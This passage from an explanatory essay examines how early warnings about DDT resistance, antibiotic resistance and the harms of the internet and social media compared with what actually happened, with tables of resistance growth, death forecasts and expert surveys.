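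| Spraying | Share of all flies killed | Survivors | Resistant share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99% | 10,010 | 0.1% |
| Second | 98.9% | 10,990 | 9% |
| Third | 90% | 100,000 | 91% |
| Fourth | 9% | 910,000 | 99.9% |

Each spraying removes 99 of every 100 ordinary flies and none of the resistant ones, so it multiplies the ratio between them by 100:

resistant ÷ ordinary after *n* sprayings = (10 ÷ 999,990) × 100ⁿ

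Someone judging DDT by its first two sprayings would have seen each kill about 99% of the flies. By then the resistant share would have grown nearly ten-thousandfold but still been too small to notice. The fourth spraying would hardly work. A weaker spray that killed only 90% of non-resistant flies would need six rounds to reach the same 91% resistant share. The scientists who expected an organised programme to eliminate the American fly were therefore wrong, because more thorough spraying also selects for resistance faster. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way.

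The calculation leaves out several factors that affect how fast resistance spreads. Many resistance genes protect a fly only weakly unless it inherits a copy from both parents, which slows the early rounds. Ordinary flies also survive in unsprayed barns and woods and then breed with resistant ones. But house flies recover quickly. A female can lay several batches of 100 to 150 eggs, and an egg becomes an adult in nine to twelve days in warm conditions, according to the pesticide industry's Insecticide Resistance Action Committee (IRAC).

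Events in Italy were much like those in the table. Buckley's *Environmental Effects of DDT* dates the first recognised failure to 1947 in southern Italy, where DDT had controlled flies exceptionally well a year earlier. *Invention & Technology* reports resistant flies and mosquitoes in Italy from 1946, so the failures may have begun earlier. In the American South, householders told health officials that DDT had worked much better on flies in 1945 and 1946 than it did afterwards, and complaints became numerous in 1947. Lyman and Bradley (1951) compared sprayed and unsprayed houses in about 30,000 inspections over the next three years. Spraying still helped, since about twice as many sprayed as unsprayed houses had no flies, but it no longer came close to eliminating them.

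People foresaw resistance more than thirty years ahead, but nobody seems to have foreseen how fast it would come. Melander had expected a spray to last about 20 years, and DDT lasted about two against the house fly. Wigglesworth knew of a similarly fast case but did not apply its timescale to DDT. He reported that growers in California had recently hailed tartar emetic as the perfect control for citrus thrips, a small insect that damages fruit, and that it had stopped working within two years. In early 1946 USDA entomologists announced that they had bred DDT-resistant flies in the laboratory, and a writer in the journal Science thought the same might happen outdoors "in time". The department's entomology bureau still "saw no danger of a race of superflies", in the words of Time, although the bureau had begun to hear of resistant flies in barnyards. Its *Report of the Chief of the Bureau of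 Entomology and Plant Quarantine* (1949) had the heading "House flies develop resistance to DDT".

### The harms that came to light late

DDT's worst effects on wildlife came from its persistence, which had been one of its main attractions. Simmons wrote in 1945 that ducks had carried enough DDT on their feathers from a treated pond to an untreated one to kill the mosquito larvae there. He saw this as evidence of the chemical's power, but it also showed that DDT could spread beyond the places where it was applied, and few people seem to have considered how far.

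Scientists learned in the 1950s that DDT and related pesticides build up in animals along the food chain. After towns sprayed their elms against the beetle that carries Dutch elm disease, earthworms took in DDT from the leaves, and robins died from eating the worms, some of them the spring after the spraying. At Clear Lake in California, officials used DDD, a close relative of DDT, against gnats at 0.02 parts per million of water. Researchers later measured 10 parts per million in plankton, 903 in the fat of fish that ate plankton, and 2,134 in the fat of fish-eating grebes, over 100,000 times the concentration in the water. When chemists first found DDT in shark liver in the late 1950s, they assumed somebody had contaminated the sample. After a second sample gave the same result, they suspected a natural substance and then a local spill before they accepted that DDT had spread through the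 oceans.

Nobody predicted that DDT would thin eggshells. Observers noticed as early as 1947 that some bald eagles and ospreys were raising few young, but they had no explanation. In the 1960s researchers measured eggs in collections and found that shells from before 1945 were noticeably thicker than later ones. DDE, which forms when animals break DDT down, caused the thinning. Toxicologists had generally believed that breaking a poison down makes it less toxic, so they had little reason to test DDE. Tests that counted dead birds soon after spraying could not have revealed the thinning.

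Long-term harm to people is harder to classify as foreseen or unforeseen. In 1946 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, observed that DDT built up in the fat of laboratory animals, and said that the greatest gap in knowledge was the effect of small doses over many years. In 1950 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thought it "extremely likely" that people had underestimated the hazard. Specialists had therefore raised the question of long-term harm, but could not yet answer it. When Buckley wrote his account, there was still no clinical or epidemiological evidence that approved uses had harmed people, although DDT caused tumours in mice. Some other fears were plainly excessive. In the late 1960s some ecologists worried that DDT in the sea would stop plankton from making enough of the world's oxygen, which did not happen.

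### Why the warnings changed so little

US manufacturers made about 10 million pounds of DDT in 1944 and about 160 million in 1961, when production peaked. They exported much of it, and American use peaked in 1959 at 80 million pounds. People discounted warnings about DDT partly for reasons particular to it.

Most of the warnings advised careful use, which sounded easy. Time reported on an article by two government scientists, C. H. Hoffmann and J. P. Linduska. They conceded that five pounds or more of DDT an acre might poison birds and cause aphid outbreaks, but found that moderate spraying did birds and mammals little or no harm. They were right that a lower dose killed fewer birds immediately. But the early field studies counted only animals that died during or soon after spraying, so they could not detect harm from a poison that accumulates. Hayhurst's 27-month test of leaded petrol had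 the same limitation.

The law gave officials little power to prevent environmental harm from pesticides. When DDT went on sale, USDA's authority over insecticides rested on a 1910 act that protected farmers from fraud. In 1947 Congress required manufacturers to register pesticides and label them properly, but it did not discuss their wider effect on the environment. A 1954 law limited residues in food but did not cover wildlife. Even if an entomologist had been sure that spraying would ruin a marsh, no agency had a clear duty to stop it.

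Some specialists also preferred not to alarm the public. In 1946 George Decker, the head of economic entomology at the Illinois Natural History Survey, acknowledged that DDT accumulated in animal fat and milk and might endanger human health. But he advised that "this type of information should not be given wide publicity", because it might start unwarranted fears. He thought one of the greatest hazards of DDT was psychological, since nervous users blamed it for their sore throats and lumbago. He was franker among colleagues, telling a conference of entomologists in 1950 that the new insecticides often controlled one pest and produced an equally or more destructive outbreak of another.

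Decker's attitude explains only part of the silence, because the warnings did reach some newspapers. Conis (2016), in *DDT Disbelievers*, cites an Atlanta paper that told farmers to take care with DDT in August 1945. But one clipping service collected nearly 21,000 newspaper items about DDT over 18 months in 1944 and 1945, and most were glowing. Time later wrote that technical journals had often repeated the Army's warning while a delighted public "kept right on spraying". Conis also describes two sisters, Dottie Colson and Mamie Ella Plyler, who farmed near Claxton, Georgia, and wrote to officials for years about their families' sore throats, their sick cows and their dead chickens. They blamed the planes spraying their neighbours' fields and suspected DDT, but could not prove what the planes were carrying.

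Experts also disagreed, and those closest to farmers mostly defended DDT. Between 1950 and 1952, a House of Representatives committee heard evidence on chemicals in food. Knipling and Decker, along with a Public Health Service toxicologist and the chemical industry, argued that DDT was safe and opposed further regulation. FDA officials, university scientists and the baby-food maker Beech-Nut wanted more research on long-term effects. Scientists who studied wildlife or the natural enemies of pests were much more likely to notice the damage, because they were looking at the animals that DDT was not supposed to kill. G. C. Ullyett, who worked on biological control, complained in 1950 that many economic entomologists acted less like biologists than like insecticide testers or salesmen. A retired director of USDA's entomology research told the Agricultural Research Service that biological control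 lost ground because the chemicals were "so potent and so cheap".

A few warnings did change practice. In 1946 the FDA refused to allow any DDT in milk, and by 1949 USDA was recommending two other insecticides, methoxychlor and lindane, for dairy barns. The department's report for that year also describes an experiment in which beef calves had an average of 52 parts per million of DDT in their fat after five sprayings, and unsprayed calves had 25 from their mothers' milk. The bureau left its advice on beef cattle unchanged. Marshes lacked two protections that milk had: an agency that could set a limit and a public that worried about children.

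Carson, already a best-selling author, published *Silent Spring* in 1962, seventeen years after the first official warnings. The book cited about 500 references, four-fifths of them from the scientific literature. She mainly gathered what specialists already knew and explained it to everyone else. She did not ask for a complete ban, and she praised Knipling's work on alternatives, but she sometimes overstated her case. The chapter *Nature Fights Back* called chemical controls "by their very nature" self-defeating, although DDT controlled malaria in many places for years. In 1963 the president's scientific advisers recommended phasing DDT out, and in June 1972 the Environmental Protection Agency cancelled its remaining uses on American crops, after which pelicans and ospreys began to raise more young.

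### Resistance since DDT

Insects and mites also developed resistance to other insecticides. Georghiou's records list 7 resistant species in 1938, 25 in 1955 and 447 in 1984, when 17 of them could withstand all five main classes of insecticide. Only about 3% of the resistant species were useful predators or parasites, though laboratories presumably tested pests more often. Melander's idea of rotating sprays worked less well than he had hoped, because resistance to one chemical can protect an insect against another. For example, a gene that helps flies survive DDT also protects them against pyrethroids, synthetic relatives of pyrethrum that went on sale around 1980.

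Scott (2017) recalls that this time specialists realised early in the commercial life of pyrethroids that resistance could greatly shorten it. Even so, at least 23 species were resistant by 1984. Mazzoni (2015) found resistance to pyrethroids in house flies from two livestock farms in northern Italy. IRAC now lists house flies resistant to at least eight classes of insecticide, including several that chemists developed long after DDT.

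## Was antibiotic resistance a surprise?

Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria as DDT selected for resistant flies, and scientists had seen drugs fail this way before doctors could prescribe penicillin. Between 1907 and 1909, the German bacteriologist Paul Ehrlich watched trypanosomes, the parasites that cause sleeping sickness, become resistant to arsenic compounds after repeated weak doses, according to *The Silent Pandemic* (Orsini, Spagnolo and Martini, 2026). In the 1930s, synthetic drugs called sulfonamides transformed the treatment of bacterial infections. Doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore were already seeing resistant gonorrhoea in 1937, and by 1944 sulfonamides failed in more than 30% of cases. The doctors who reported this wanted the drugs sold only on prescription.

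### The first warnings about penicillin

Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain, two Oxford biochemists working on penicillin, reported in *An Enzyme from Bacteria able to Destroy Penicillin* (Nature, 28 December 1940) that bacteria could destroy the drug. This was at least two years before American doctors could obtain it. Abraham and Chain mixed a penicillin solution with an extract of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* and kept it at 37°C for three hours. The penicillin lost all its power to stop bacteria growing, while an identical solution without the extract kept its full strength. Biologists now call the enzyme penicillinase. The experiment showed how resistance could work, but not that it would spread among patients. In 1942 two Boston researchers, Charles Rammelkamp and Thelma Maxon, came closer to showing this when they found resistant staphylococci, bacteria that infect wounds and blood,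 in hospital patients. They also showed that killing staphylococci grown for generations in weak penicillin took ever higher doses.

Alexander Fleming, who had discovered penicillin in 1928, took the warning to the public. In June 1945 he told The New York Times that "the thoughtless person playing with penicillin is morally responsible" when someone else dies of a resistant infection, according to the review *Antimicrobial Stewardship in the Hospital Setting*. That December, in his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin* (1945), he repeated the warning and advised, "If you use penicillin, use enough." He illustrated it with a story about a Mr X, who buys penicillin for a sore throat and takes too little. The surviving streptococci become resistant and infect his wife, who gets pneumonia and dies because penicillin fails to cure her.

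Fleming, the most famous person in the field, gave an early, specific and public warning about resistance. But he blamed ignorant customers in a future when shops would sell penicillin to anyone. Resistance was already appearing in hospitals, where trained staff gave the drug. His remedy, a full dose, was also incomplete. It works well against bacteria that become resistant in small steps, but much less well against a strain that already makes penicillinase.

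### How quickly resistance came

Mary Barber, a bacteriologist at Hammersmith Hospital in London, tested the staphylococci she took from patients. Before 1944 she found very few resistant strains. They made up 12.5% of the total in April 1946, 38% in June 1947 and 59% in 1948. Other hospitals had similar figures. The lecture *Hospital Cross-Infection*, given some time after 1958, puts the resistant share at over 80% among in-patients and nurses.

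Barber worked out that a few resistant strains were passing from person to person. When she moved to St Thomas' Hospital, she found that new nurses soon carried resistant staphylococci in their noses and helped to spread them. So a patient could catch a resistant infection without ever having taken penicillin. In 1948 she wrote that widespread and often indiscriminate use of penicillin, particularly to prevent infections rather than cure them, was "seriously menacing its future reputation". Fleming had not said when the danger would arrive or how fast it would grow. Within three years of his lecture, resistant strains were the majority in a leading London hospital.

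### The optimism, and a quotation nobody can find

Fleming was also hopeful, suggesting in the same Nobel lecture that chemists might alter penicillin "so that all its disadvantages may be removed". The *Hospital Cross-Infection* lecturer thought that a penicillin immune to penicillinase would solve the staphylococcal problem. Chemists soon produced one, methicillin, but it did not solve the problem. Doctors in Britain found staphylococci resistant to it in 1961, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Antibiotics and Antimicrobial Resistance in the Aquaculture Sector*.

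The usual evidence for the period's complacency is a remark attributed to William Stewart, the US Surgeon General from 1965 to 1969, that it was "time to close the book on infectious diseases". Spellberg and Taylor-Blake (2013), in *On the exoneration of Dr. William H. Stewart*, searched newspapers, medical journals and congressional records and found no sign that he said it. A 1994 bestseller attributed the idea to a speech he gave in 1967, but the text of that speech contains nothing like it. Stewart told his audience that "Warning flags are still flying in the communicable disease field." Spellberg and Taylor-Blake trace the legend to a 1989 conference on emerging viruses. Stewart did not attend, and the speakers seem to have relied on a second-hand memory of another speech.

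That other speech, at Johns Hopkins in 1968, explains the mistake. Stewart said that the use of microbiology had "just about caught up with the frontiers of public need", which was optimistic enough that a listener could remember it as a declaration of victory. But he also said that society would always need to stay vigilant, and he had good reason to move money towards heart disease and cancer, since far fewer Americans were dying of infections.

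The complacency was real. Spellberg and Taylor-Blake cite other sources, including a Nobel laureate and a medical dean, for the belief between 1948 and the mid-1980s that medicine had beaten infectious disease. Experts at a 1959 WHO meeting on antibiotic resistance could not agree on what "resistance" meant, and WHO did not take on monitoring it. Orsini and colleagues suspect that officials trusted researchers and drug companies to keep ahead of the bacteria.

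### What the early warnings left out

Fleming and Barber worried that resistant bacteria would multiply and infect other people. In the early 1960s scientists in Japan realised that resistance could also pass from one bacterium to another. Japanese doctors had used sulfonamides heavily against *Shigella*, which causes dysentery, and by 1952 only about 20% of samples were still sensitive to them. From 1957 laboratories found more strains each year that resisted several drugs at once. The cause was plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria can copy and pass to other bacteria, even those of a different species.

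Plasmids can carry resistance from a harmless gut bacterium to a dangerous one, and they can link resistance to several drugs. If a plasmid carries genes against four drugs, treating a patient with any one of them favours bacteria that resist all four. By the mid-1960s some writers warned that without drastic action doctors might return to a "pre-antibiotic Middle Ages". That forecast was too gloomy, at least about the timing. About sixty years later, in WHO's 2023 surveillance data, five in six laboratory-confirmed infections were still sensitive to the antibiotics doctors use against them. *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025* notes that 48% of countries did not report, so the data are patchy.

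Fleming also did not mention animals, but farmers were soon mixing small amounts of antibiotics into feed because it made livestock grow faster. Feeding a herd weak doses for months is close to how laboratories breed resistant bacteria. In 1969 a British government committee under the biologist Michael Swann concluded that this endangered human health, and recommended keeping the antibiotics that doctors relied on out of feed unless a vet prescribed them. Britain adopted much of the advice. *Advancements in alternative approaches to address antimicrobial resistance in bacterial pneumonia* dates the European Union's ban on several antibiotic growth promoters to 1999. The EU banned the rest in 2006.

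The optimists' largest mistake was probably assuming that new drugs would keep arriving. Chemists discovered most of today's antibiotic classes in a few decades from the 1940s, and anyone extending that trend would have expected many more. Later discoveries were harder, and antibiotics were a poor business. Patients take them for days rather than years, and doctors rightly save new ones for infections that nothing else will cure, so companies earn least from the drugs that are most important to hold back. *To Push or To Pull* (2021) treats this as a market failure that governments must correct. Regulators have approved 13 new antibiotics against priority bacteria since 2017, but most candidates in late development are variations on existing classes, to which many bacteria already have some resistance.

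Forecasters also had no steady rate to extrapolate. Penicillin-resistant staphylococci became common within a few years, whereas doctors began using vancomycin in 1958 and resistant enterococci (a group of gut bacteria) did not appear until 1988.

### Why each prescription looks worthwhile

An antibiotic benefits the patient who takes it, but the harm from added resistance falls on everyone. Economists call this a shared-resource problem, like overfishing. The victim in Fleming's story lives with the person who misused the drug, but in practice the victim is usually a stranger, perhaps years later and in another country, and nobody can trace the death to a particular prescription.

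The size of the conflict depends on how ill the patient is. Antibiotics cut the risk of death from pneumonia caught outside hospital by about 25 percentage points, according to *The future of antibiotics* (2014), which calls the estimate conservative. The other numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| 100,000 courses given for | Patients saved | Deaths from the added resistance |
|---|---|---|
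| Pneumonia | 25,000 | 10 |
| Sore throats | 1 | 10 |

Treating the pneumonia is plainly right, but treating the sore throats saves one life and causes ten deaths. A course of antibiotics has a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving a sore-throat patient's life. If the ten deaths fall at random in a country of 10 million people, the course adds only about 1 in 100 billion to his own risk of dying from resistance. A doctor who considers only the patient in the room will therefore prescribe in both cases. Drug companies encouraged this. Poupard's (2015) review of the history *The Antibiotic Era* describes reformers who recognised irrational use early and spent many years struggling against very heavy marketing.

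*Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption* (Singer et al., 2026) compares antibiotic use with resistance in more than 30 million bacterial samples from 114 countries. It estimates that 10% lower use would be associated with about 38,000 fewer deaths a year from resistance, roughly 3% of all such deaths and 0.5% of all deaths from bacterial disease. The estimate is based on differences between countries, which may have other causes, and poor countries are underrepresented in the data. Still, it suggests that cutting antibiotic use would not quickly undo the damage from resistance.

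In a July 2026 *Lancet* article excerpted in HIFA's *Lancet* (2026), Ramanan Laxminarayan and colleagues point out that many people who die with resistant infections never received the correct antibiotic, because of misdiagnosis, shortage or price. A general campaign for fewer antibiotics could harm those patients.

### Forecasts of deaths in 2050

The best-known forecast of the harm comes from a review that the British government commissioned from the economist Jim O'Neill. In 2014 it projected that drug resistance could kill 10 million people a year by 2050, up from about 700,000, unless the world acted. Newspapers, experts and health agencies repeated the number, usually without stating any conditions.

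de Kraker, Stewardson and Harbarth (2016), in *Will 10 Million People Die a Year due to Antimicrobial Resistance*, took the calculation apart. The consultancy KPMG, whose model produced the figure, began with bloodstream infections that European hospitals had reported. Large specialist hospitals, which treat the sickest patients, supplied a disproportionate share, yet KPMG applied their rates to whole countries and then used the European average for the rest of the world. It estimated infections elsewhere in the body from ratios in two small studies, one of which included only four bloodstream infections with methicillin-resistant staphylococci. It then multiplied by death rates whose derivation nobody had published.

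The future scenario also assumed that resistance would rise sharply by 40 percentage points and then stay level, and that the number of infections would double. De Kraker and colleagues found no data to support either assumption, and the review gave no range of uncertainty. They agreed that the problem was serious and growing, but objected that such a shaky number could undermine the case for dealing with it. The number may have strengthened that case at first, since Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024), in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, credit it with helping to make resistance a leading health issue.

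Naghavi and colleagues produced the main alternative, using 520 million records and covering 204 countries and territories. They count deaths in two ways, which answer different questions:

- A death is *attributable* to resistance if the patient would have survived the same infection had the bacteria been susceptible to the drugs.
- A death is *associated* with resistance if the patient would have survived with no infection at all. This count includes many people whom a susceptible infection would also have killed.

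In a hospital study published in 2026, 377 of every 1,000 patients with resistant infections died within 28 days, compared with 300 of every 1,000 with susceptible infections. All 377 deaths are associated with resistance, but only about 77 are attributable to it, before adjusting for how ill the patients were.

| Deaths per year worldwide | 1990 | 2021 | 2050 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributable | 1.06 million | 1.14 million | 1.91 million (1.56–2.26 million) |
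| Associated | 4.78 million | 4.71 million | 8.22 million (6.85–9.65 million) |

The associated deaths include the attributable ones, so adding the two rows would count some deaths twice. The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026) makes that mistake, reporting more than a million deaths that resistance caused and 4.7 million "others". O'Neill's review estimated deaths that resistance itself would cause, so it is fairer to compare his 10 million with the 1.91 million attributable deaths, about a fifth as many, than with the 8.22 million associated ones. Even that comparison is rough, because O'Neill included resistant malaria and HIV, but his starting figure was probably too low.

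Naghavi and colleagues expect 39.1 million deaths attributable to antibiotic resistance between 2025 and 2050. Most of the increase in annual deaths comes from a larger and older population, and they expect the age-adjusted death rate to fall from 14.2 per 100,000 people in 2022 to 12.4 in 2050. Similarly, between 1990 and 2019, population growth and ageing added about 2.5 million associated deaths a year, and changes in the bacteria and their resistance added roughly 0.7 to 0.9 million, but fewer infections and better care prevented 3.1 million. Forecasting the size of this harm therefore requires forecasting birth rates, vaccination, sanitation and hospital care as well as changes in bacteria.

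The newest evidence suggests that this model's estimates may be too low for some places. Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* (2026) describes the hospital study, which followed nearly 10,000 patients with severe infections in 41 Asian hospitals. Resistance accounted for 19.8% of the deaths, while earlier modelling had estimated 10.5%. The gap was widest in poorer countries, and in rich ones resistance made little or no difference to survival. The study covered patients with bloodstream infections and pneumonia from ventilators, so its result is not a reason to double the global total. But it shows that forecasters are still unsure how many people resistance kills now, let alone in 2050.

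### Who acted

Some people acted on the warnings. Barber returned to Hammersmith in 1958 as a professor and tested policies to limit resistance, which proved very effective against resistant staphylococci there. Swann's committee changed what British farmers could put in feed. These successes were local, but bacteria and their plasmids spread from place to place.

Governments worldwide have been much slower. WHO adopted a global action plan in 2015, 70 years after Fleming's lecture. According to EconoTimes' *WHO Finds AMR Plans Lag as Study Projects 39.1 Million Deaths* (2026), 173 of the 183 countries that WHO surveyed had a national plan by 2026, but only 42 were funding, carrying out and monitoring theirs. Only 36% had a national laboratory able to test for resistance in all the bacteria and fungi that WHO tracks.

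Antibiotic resistance was a surprise only in its speed and scale. Scientists warned of it before most patients had received penicillin, and the public could read about it in a newspaper. No early forecaster seems to have said how fast it would spread or how many people it would kill. Most of those who could have limited it relied on new drugs instead.

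## What did early forecasts of the internet and social media get wrong?

Researchers have already collected many early predictions about the internet, whereas finding out who warned of smog or resistant bacteria means searching old newspapers and journals one at a time. In 2003 Janna Anderson, a professor at Elon University in North Carolina, and 65 undergraduates collected predictions about computer networks made between 1990 and 1995, just before the internet reached most homes. The university's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* contains more than 4,200 statements from about 1,000 people. The Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, helped pay for the collection, and since 2004 it has worked with Elon to survey experts about the internet's future.

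### What people predicted in the early 1990s

The collectors listed 200 well-known internet figures, then spent eight months searching books, newspapers and magazines for predictions by them and anyone else. People who had written books about the future, such as Bill Gates of Microsoft and Nicholas Negroponte of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), are slightly over-represented. Elon University did not mark the predictions right or wrong, because in 2003 it was too early to judge most of them. The collection can therefore be used to show that someone made a prediction, but not to calculate a hit rate or precision.

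Crime was an easy harm to foresee. William J. Mitchell, dean of architecture at MIT, wrote in 1994, "Telemolesters will lurk. Telethugs will reach out and punch someone" (quoted by Elon University). He also expected the network to change prostitution, as the telephone had by replacing the brothel with the call girl. In January 1995 the journalist Vic Sussman wrote that people were forming communities "based on affinity rather than geography", and that courts would have to work out where and how to investigate crimes in them. His example, in Elon University's collection, was a Californian couple whom a Memphis jury had convicted of obscenity because a postal inspector there had downloaded pictures from their computer. Another contributor to the collection expected that parents would have to control what children saw online.

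Most of these harms are misuse, and forecasters could find them by asking what criminals already did and imagining it on a network.

Clifford Stoll, an astrophysicist and computer security expert, foresaw some of the internet's side effects but underestimated the technology. In "The Internet? Bah!", a 1995 Newsweek article, he complained that nobody checked the information online and that online communities were a poor substitute for human contact. He also argued that online shopping was a fantasy and that no database would replace the daily newspaper. In a round-up of mid-1990s forecasts, Quartz judged that his concerns were real but his conclusion was false. Stoll had assumed that a technology with these faults would fail. He later called the article a howler.

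### What the experts expected from 2004

Fox, Anderson and Rainie (2005) surveyed 1,286 people for *The Future of the Internet* in the autumn of 2004, when Facebook was a few months old and open only to students at some colleges. About half the respondents had been online since before 1993. Fox and colleagues wrote the predictions, and respondents agreed, disagreed or challenged the wording.

| Prediction for 2014 | Agreed | Disagreed or challenged |
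|---|---|---|
| *Benefits* | | |
| Most students take some classes online | 57% | 27% |
| People make and share much more art, music and writing | 54% | 27% |
| Civic involvement rises substantially | 42% | 42% |
| Health care improves substantially | 39% | 41% |
| Larger social networks make people more trusting | 39% | 47% |
| Most Americans vote online, and turnout rises | 32% | 50% |
| *Harms* | | |
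| A devastating attack on the network or power grid | 66% | 18% |
| More surveillance, and more arrests that result from it | 59% | 23% |
| Extremist groups grow | 48% | 33% |
| Most people filter out opposing views, and politics polarises | 32% | 50% |

On average, 44% of respondents agreed with a benefit and 51% with a harm. Excluding the attack, which is not a side effect, the average for harms is 46%, so these experts accepted harms about as readily as benefits. The averages are rough because the statements predict changes of very different sizes and several combine two claims. An expert who expected people to filter their news, but did not expect politics to polarise as a result, could not give that answer. The researchers also supplied the harms, so the survey could not show which ones the experts would have thought of unprompted.

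The forecast about online voting was a false alarm, since Americans still cast almost none of their votes online. The prediction about filtering had equally little support, but filtering is now one of the most familiar complaints about social media.

In 2004, Fox and colleagues also asked experts what had surprised them about the previous ten years. The pleasant surprises included search engines and blogs. Most of the unpleasant ones were benefits that had not arrived: schools had barely changed, poor and rural people still lacked access, and political institutions had gained little. The experts regretted expecting too much of the internet more than failing to foresee its harms.

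Pew and Elon later surveyed experts about 2020, and *Predicting the Internet* (Vogels, Rainie and Anderson, 2020) revisited eight of the forecasts. In 2005–06, 72% of experts had agreed that the internet would make governments, businesses and other institutions significantly more efficient and responsive. In 2011, 51% expected technology firms to protect users from government interference. But experts were not always hopeful. In one survey, 56% rejected the idea that the internet would make people much more tolerant. One of them, the digital strategist Christine Boese, said in 2020 that she had expected more polarisation and extremism but not a country whose citizens disagreed about basic reality.

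The largest majority, 81%, agreed in 2009–10 that the internet would make people more intelligent by 2020. Only 16% chose the opposite statement, that it would not and might even lower the IQs of heavy users. Both statements named Nicholas Carr, who had argued in The Atlantic in 2008 that searching and browsing were weakening his ability to concentrate. Respondents had therefore heard the warning, and most rejected it. Carr thinks later research has proved him right. Vogels and colleagues find the evidence mixed, with signs that the internet harms attention but also that people use it effectively to find information.

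Jamais Cascio, a futurist who had written a rebuttal to Carr, told Vogels and colleagues that he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion. He said he and other futurists had thought of the internet as a tool for the mind, taken "mind" to mean intelligence, and overlooked that people mainly used the internet to interact with each other. The 2004 survey fits his account. Experts rated how much the internet would change various institutions on a scale from 1 to 10, and gave news and publishing an average of 8.5, but families and neighbourhoods only 6.2 each.

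### Fragmentation and loneliness

Academics did warn about the internet's effect on relationships well before social media. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson (1996), in *Electronic Communities*, asked whether the internet would create a global village or divide people into "cyberbalkans", separate groups that share an interest and ignore everyone else. They reasoned that attention is limited, so someone who can reach a million people still has time for only a few dozen a day. When people can choose those few dozen by personal preference instead of by distance, the group they choose can be less varied than their neighbors.

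They expressed this as a model. Each person has a list of numbers recording how much they know about each topic, and the similarity of two people is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

similarity = (P · Q) ÷ (|P| × |Q|)

It is 1 if two people's lists are in the same proportions and 0 if they have no topic in common. Suppose a society has five groups, each with its own topic. Everybody starts with one unit of knowledge about their own group's topic and learns one more unit from each of ten contacts. People reserve some contacts for their own group and spread the rest evenly over all five.

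| Contacts reserved for own group | Knowledge of the five topics | Similarity to someone in another group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 7, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 11, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

In the model, reserving half of one's contacts removes two-thirds of the similarity. The model can also give the opposite result, because people who want more variety than their neighbourhood offers will use the internet to find it. In the longer version, Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson (1997) concluded that "no single scenario is inevitable". They also noticed a feedback loop in which filters show people more of what they like, which sharpens their tastes and narrows the filters further.

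In 1995, Robert Kraut and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University began giving Pittsburgh families computers and free internet access. *Internet paradox* (1998) reports on 169 people in 73 of these households during their first year or two online. Heavier users talked less with their families, had smaller social circles, and became lonelier and more depressed. Kraut called this a paradox because participants used the internet largely to communicate, which usually makes people feel better. Every household had gone online, so he could compare heavy users only with light ones. *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001) describes the effects as "small but reliable".

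The warning made headlines, and the Belfer Center at Harvard imagined worried parents wanting to get rid of the computer. But *Internet Paradox Revisited* (Kraut, Kiesler and colleagues, 2001) followed up 208 of the participants three years later and found that the harm had faded. In a second sample of 406 people who had recently bought a computer or television, internet use generally went with better communication and well-being, though introverts and people with little support did worse. One plausible reason is that more of people's friends and relatives had come online by then. If so, this harm depended on the number of users, as smog did, but shrank as that number grew.

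The legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned of the internet's political risks in *Republic.com* (2001), arguing that democracy needs citizens to share experiences and to come across topics and opinions they did not choose. He took the phrase "the Daily Me" from Negroponte, who had used it for a newspaper that each reader designs. In an essay the same year, *Democracy and the Internet*, Sunstein added an explanation based on group polarisation, in which like-minded people who discuss a subject usually end up with a more extreme version of the view they started with. This happens because most of the arguments they hear point one way, and because people adjust their opinions to look good to the group.

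In *Shaking Hands*, the sociologist Schudson replied to Sunstein that people get common experience from everyday life as well as from the media, so the concern was "not misplaced" but "exaggerated". Sunstein maintained that he had never said the world he warned about would come, only that it could, and in an afterword to the paperback edition he judged the internet good for democracy on balance. His warning is hard to score because a forecast that something could happen is not a false alarm if it doesn't happen, and deserves less credit than a firm prediction if it does.

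### What the warnings left out

By 2001 people had described most parts of modern social media. In 1995 Gates imagined a pocket-sized "wallet PC" that would send messages, store photographs and show maps. Negroponte imagined the personalised page. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson pointed to a new patent for personalised advertisements on cable television, and noted that other people might filter information for users without the users' knowledge.

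None of them described the business that would combine these parts. A social media company sells advertising, so it earns more the longer people look at its app. Its software predicts from each person's past behaviour which posts will keep them looking, and puts those posts at the top of a feed that never ends. Because the feed is on a phone, people can open it in any spare minute. Sunstein and most others who worried about filtering assumed that users would choose what they saw. In 1996 American judges found as a fact that internet users "seldom encounter content" by accident, a finding that Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson quoted in support of their model. People now see things they didn't look for all day, as Sunstein wanted, but a company selects those things to hold attention rather than to inform citizens.

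The evidence that ranked feeds cause the harms of social media is weaker than their critics suggest, so forecasters' failure to foresee these feeds may not explain why they missed the harms.

### Which harms researchers have shown

Young Americans' mental health worsened as social media spread. The number of people aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018. Many other things changed over those years, so the timing alone is weak evidence that social media was the cause. Comparing heavy and light users is not much better, since depression may lead people to spend more or less time online. Hancock and colleagues pooled 226 studies of such correlations in 2022, but pooling studies does not remove any bias they share.

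Facebook's early growth provided a better test. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other American colleges one group at a time before admitting the public in September 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin matched its arrival dates at 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national survey of student health. Their method compares changes in students' health between colleges. For example, if depression rose from 25% to 28% of students at a college that had just received Facebook, and from 25% to 26% at one still waiting, the estimated effect would be two percentage points, provided that both colleges would otherwise have followed the same trend.

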